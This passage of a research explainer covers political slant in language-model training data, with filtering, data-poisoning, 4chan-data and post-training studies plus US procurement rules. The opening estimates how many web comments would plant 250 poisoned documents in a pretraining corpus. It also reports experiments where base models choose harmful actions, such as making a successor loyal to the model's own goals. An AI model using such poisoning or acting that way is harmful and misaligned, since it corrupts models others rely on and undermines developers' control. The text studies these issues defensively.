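Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating more strictly. WordPress runs on 85% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues found, and its default settings let them post anonymously on their own test site, so changing those settings would affect much of the web. But attackers would still have enough pages to post on. A comment on a crawled comment page has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so getting 250 planted documents into it would take roughly 6,300 comments.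 At the rate Graf and colleagues measured, an archive as large as Common Crawl's latest has about 73 million comment pages. If owners closed nine in ten of them, 7 million would remain.

### Removing political text altogether

A more drastic option is to remove heavily political text, whoever wrote it. The best evidence that developers can filter a subject out of a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. They then trained some models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and others of the same size on the unfiltered text.

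The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed facts when the questions didn't list possible answers, and their general knowledge hardly changed. They also resisted relearning the facts during 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times as much training as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. They could still use such facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. A model trained without political text could likewise pick up a slant from search results.

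Filtering out politically slanted text would remove little of the data, since Ceron and colleagues labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as left-leaning or right-leaning. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, as opposed to tendencies such as toxicity. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers.

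A political slant, like toxicity, is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of a laboratory technique. A model can learn which attitudes go together from film reviews, obituaries and workplace advice, which no political filter would remove. Most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left, although the statements used to train them contained almost no politics.

An imperfect filter could make the imbalance worse. On news articles, Ceron and colleagues' latest classifier detected 75% of the right-leaning documents but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If a corpus had 180 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones, about the ratio in Dolma 3, a filter with those error rates would leave 74 left-leaning documents and 25 right-leaning ones. The corpus would contain much less political text, but the ratio would rise from 1.8 to about 3. The classifier missed fewer documents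 in a sample of general web text, but its error rates there also give a ratio of about 3.

Filtering can also increase a careful campaign's share of the documents on a topic. Suppose other people have written 2,000 documents about the town bypass and a campaign adds 100 that read like dry background, giving it a 4.8% share. If a filter removes 1,500 of the other documents because they argue openly but keeps all of the campaign's, that share rises to 16.7%.

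### Adding text instead of removing it

The closest controlled test of filtering an attitude out of training data concerns attitudes toward AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because the web contains so much writing about dangerous AI. They used a list of terms to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents, mostly text about AI. They then gave base models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

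| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect than the filter, even though the added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. The stories were generated to match the main questions, about 2,800 for each, so a large effect there is unsurprising. The textbook questions are the better test because no stories matched them. The effect also lasted through identical post-training. When a prompt then told the models to behave well, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

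If politics works the same way, a developer could shift a slant further by adding text than by removing it. But the developer would have to choose which opinions to write and add them to the corpus in bulk, which is the same technique as data poisoning, applied to its own model.

### What happens when a model learns from 4chan?

Excluding a single community seems less drastic than excluding a subject. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an unpleasant community's text a model should learn from, using posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They trained versions of Olmo with 1 billion parameters on a fixed set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added 4chan posts in shares from 0% to 25%. They trained each mixture twice.

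They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and used an automatic tool to rate the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. Without any correction, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. The researchers also tried several corrections, including steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%.

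| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
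| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before correction, the model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the model that had not, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction. The gap was small after training on example conversations and much larger after training on preference pairs. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the model without 4chan.

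Li and colleagues explain this through the way models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

E*ᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it. If a corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity probably overlaps with unrelated concepts, and pushing against it damages them too.

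Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising the average loss from 2.60 to 2.88 in the model trained without 4chan and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the one trained with it. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left the two models with almost the same loss, 2.63 and 2.65. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was still less toxic on both tests.

General ability barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data (the peak) and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would give 25%, so all these models were weak. On eight other tests, the averages stayed at 51% or 52%.

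The experiment is a good reason not to assume that excluding a community makes a finished chatbot better behaved. Similarly, Tice and colleagues' model trained on stories of AI behaving badly made more harmful choices than the unfiltered model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. A developer who releases the base model has more reason to exclude such text, because users would get the model without post-training.

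The result may not extend to political slant, though. Li and colleagues measured the toxicity of the models' writing, not its politics, even though their 4chan posts came from a political board. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, while people disagree about which way a political answer should move. No forum supplies close to 10% of a real corpus, either. Excluding a community might also change how a model describes it. If a developer removed FreeRepublic but kept articles about it, the model would learn the forum's views mostly from outsiders, many of them critics.

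### Correcting the model after pretraining

Developers can also leave the corpus alone and train the model to treat the two sides alike. Phan and colleagues, whose paired prompts test whether a chatbot handles comparable subjects evenly, turned that test into a training method in May 2026. They used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. For some prompts, a judge model rewarded direct, useful answers. For the rest, it compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, both written by AI, and gave the highest reward for landing halfway between them:

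reward = balance score × helpfulness score

Sentiment consistency measures whether the model frames both sides alike, and helpfulness consistency measures whether it fully answers requests about both sides. The two scores are multiplied, so refusing both sides equally earns nothing. The table gives the results, scored by a different judge model from the one used in training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
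|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Phan and colleagues raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98% on a separate public test of even-handedness, which gives the model matching requests from opposing political sides. Prompting was much less useful. When they gave Claude models a prompt Anthropic had written to encourage even-handedness, framing became more balanced but helpfulness fell by about as much. Their training topics are mostly American and Western, and they tested only single exchanges, so the method might miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

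Another possibility is to label the data, since a model might learn to recognise slanted writing and avoid it on request. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on answers written from four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version, each prompt named the position of the answer. They then asked for "unbiased" answers, a label the model had not seen in training, and scored the model on the same public set of paired requests.

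The model trained on labelled answers was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for one trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so labelling undid just under half of the drop caused by the slanted answers. The original model also refused requests more often. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured a familiar style, because one Claude model wrote the answers and another scored them.

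These methods don't require anyone to know where a slant came from, which helps because attribution is so unreliable. But their effects may not last. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text, while filtering remained effective. Phan and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the slant back. The risk is greatest for open models, because anyone can train them further.

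### Balanced by what measure?

A developer needs a target to rebalance a corpus, and reasonable targets conflict. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 documents about a proposed bypass support it. The supporting documents are articles in the local newspaper and attract 70% of all readers, while a survey finds that 55% of voters want the road. The developer could set the supporters' share at a third, 70% or 55%, depending on whether the target is document count, readership or public opinion.

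| Meaning of "balanced" | Share of text that should support the road |
|---|---|
| Each side has the same number of documents | 50% |
| Documents count according to how many people read them | 70% |
| Each side counts according to its voters | 55% |
| Claims agree with the evidence | No fixed share |

The last row has no number because the evidence might show that the road would both shorten journeys and destroy a wetland, and whether the journeys matter more is a value judgment.

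The same conflict arises in Dolma 3, a real training corpus. To include equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, a developer would have to drop about 43% of the left-leaning ones or give each right-leaning one 1.8 times the weight. Weighting news outlets by readership would probably keep much of the left lean, since most of the popular American outlets that Ceron and colleagues counted lean left. Weighting by voters would require deciding which countries' voters to count, because people in many countries use the same English-language model.

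Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political make-up of their data rather than give every opinion equal space, which would mean including defences of Nazism. Their correlations don't establish causation, so a developer who reached an agreed balance might still get a slanted model. Existing filters provide little evidence about whether filtering would remove the slant, because differently filtered corpora have similar political profiles.

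Correction after pretraining needs a target too. Phan and colleagues reward the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, but they note that the midpoint isn't necessarily what most people agree on. If the AI-written examples are more extreme on one side, the midpoint shifts toward that side. They suggest using the views of a citizens' assembly instead, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue and make recommendations. The midpoint can also conflict with accuracy on issues such as climate change, where one political side may be closer to the evidence.

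### What American rules require

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Donald Trump signed in July 2025, sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the models the US government buys, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply them. The memo says that models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Both principles therefore concern what a model tells its users, not the political mix of its training data.

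The Office of Management and Budget's memo on "woke AI" addresses training data only through disclosure. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) reports that agencies must collect enough information to judge whether a model complies, which may include a summary of how the developer trained it. They can also ask for more detail about pretraining and post-training, but the memo tells them to avoid requesting sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters.

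The Defense Department issued contract templates in October 2026. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. For riskier uses, officials may ask about training, evaluations and content moderation.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved away from the order's wording. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that its final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne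 McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people.

In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) objects that the executive order assumes a properly designed model produces neutral truth, and that this assumption is itself ideological. The objection is strongest for questions of value, such as how high taxes should be. It is much easier to test whether a model gets dates and statistics right.

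These rules cover only models that the government buys. If a supplier's model gave slanted answers, the supplier could write a new system prompt or do more post-training. The two principles would not require it to change the web text the model was trained on.
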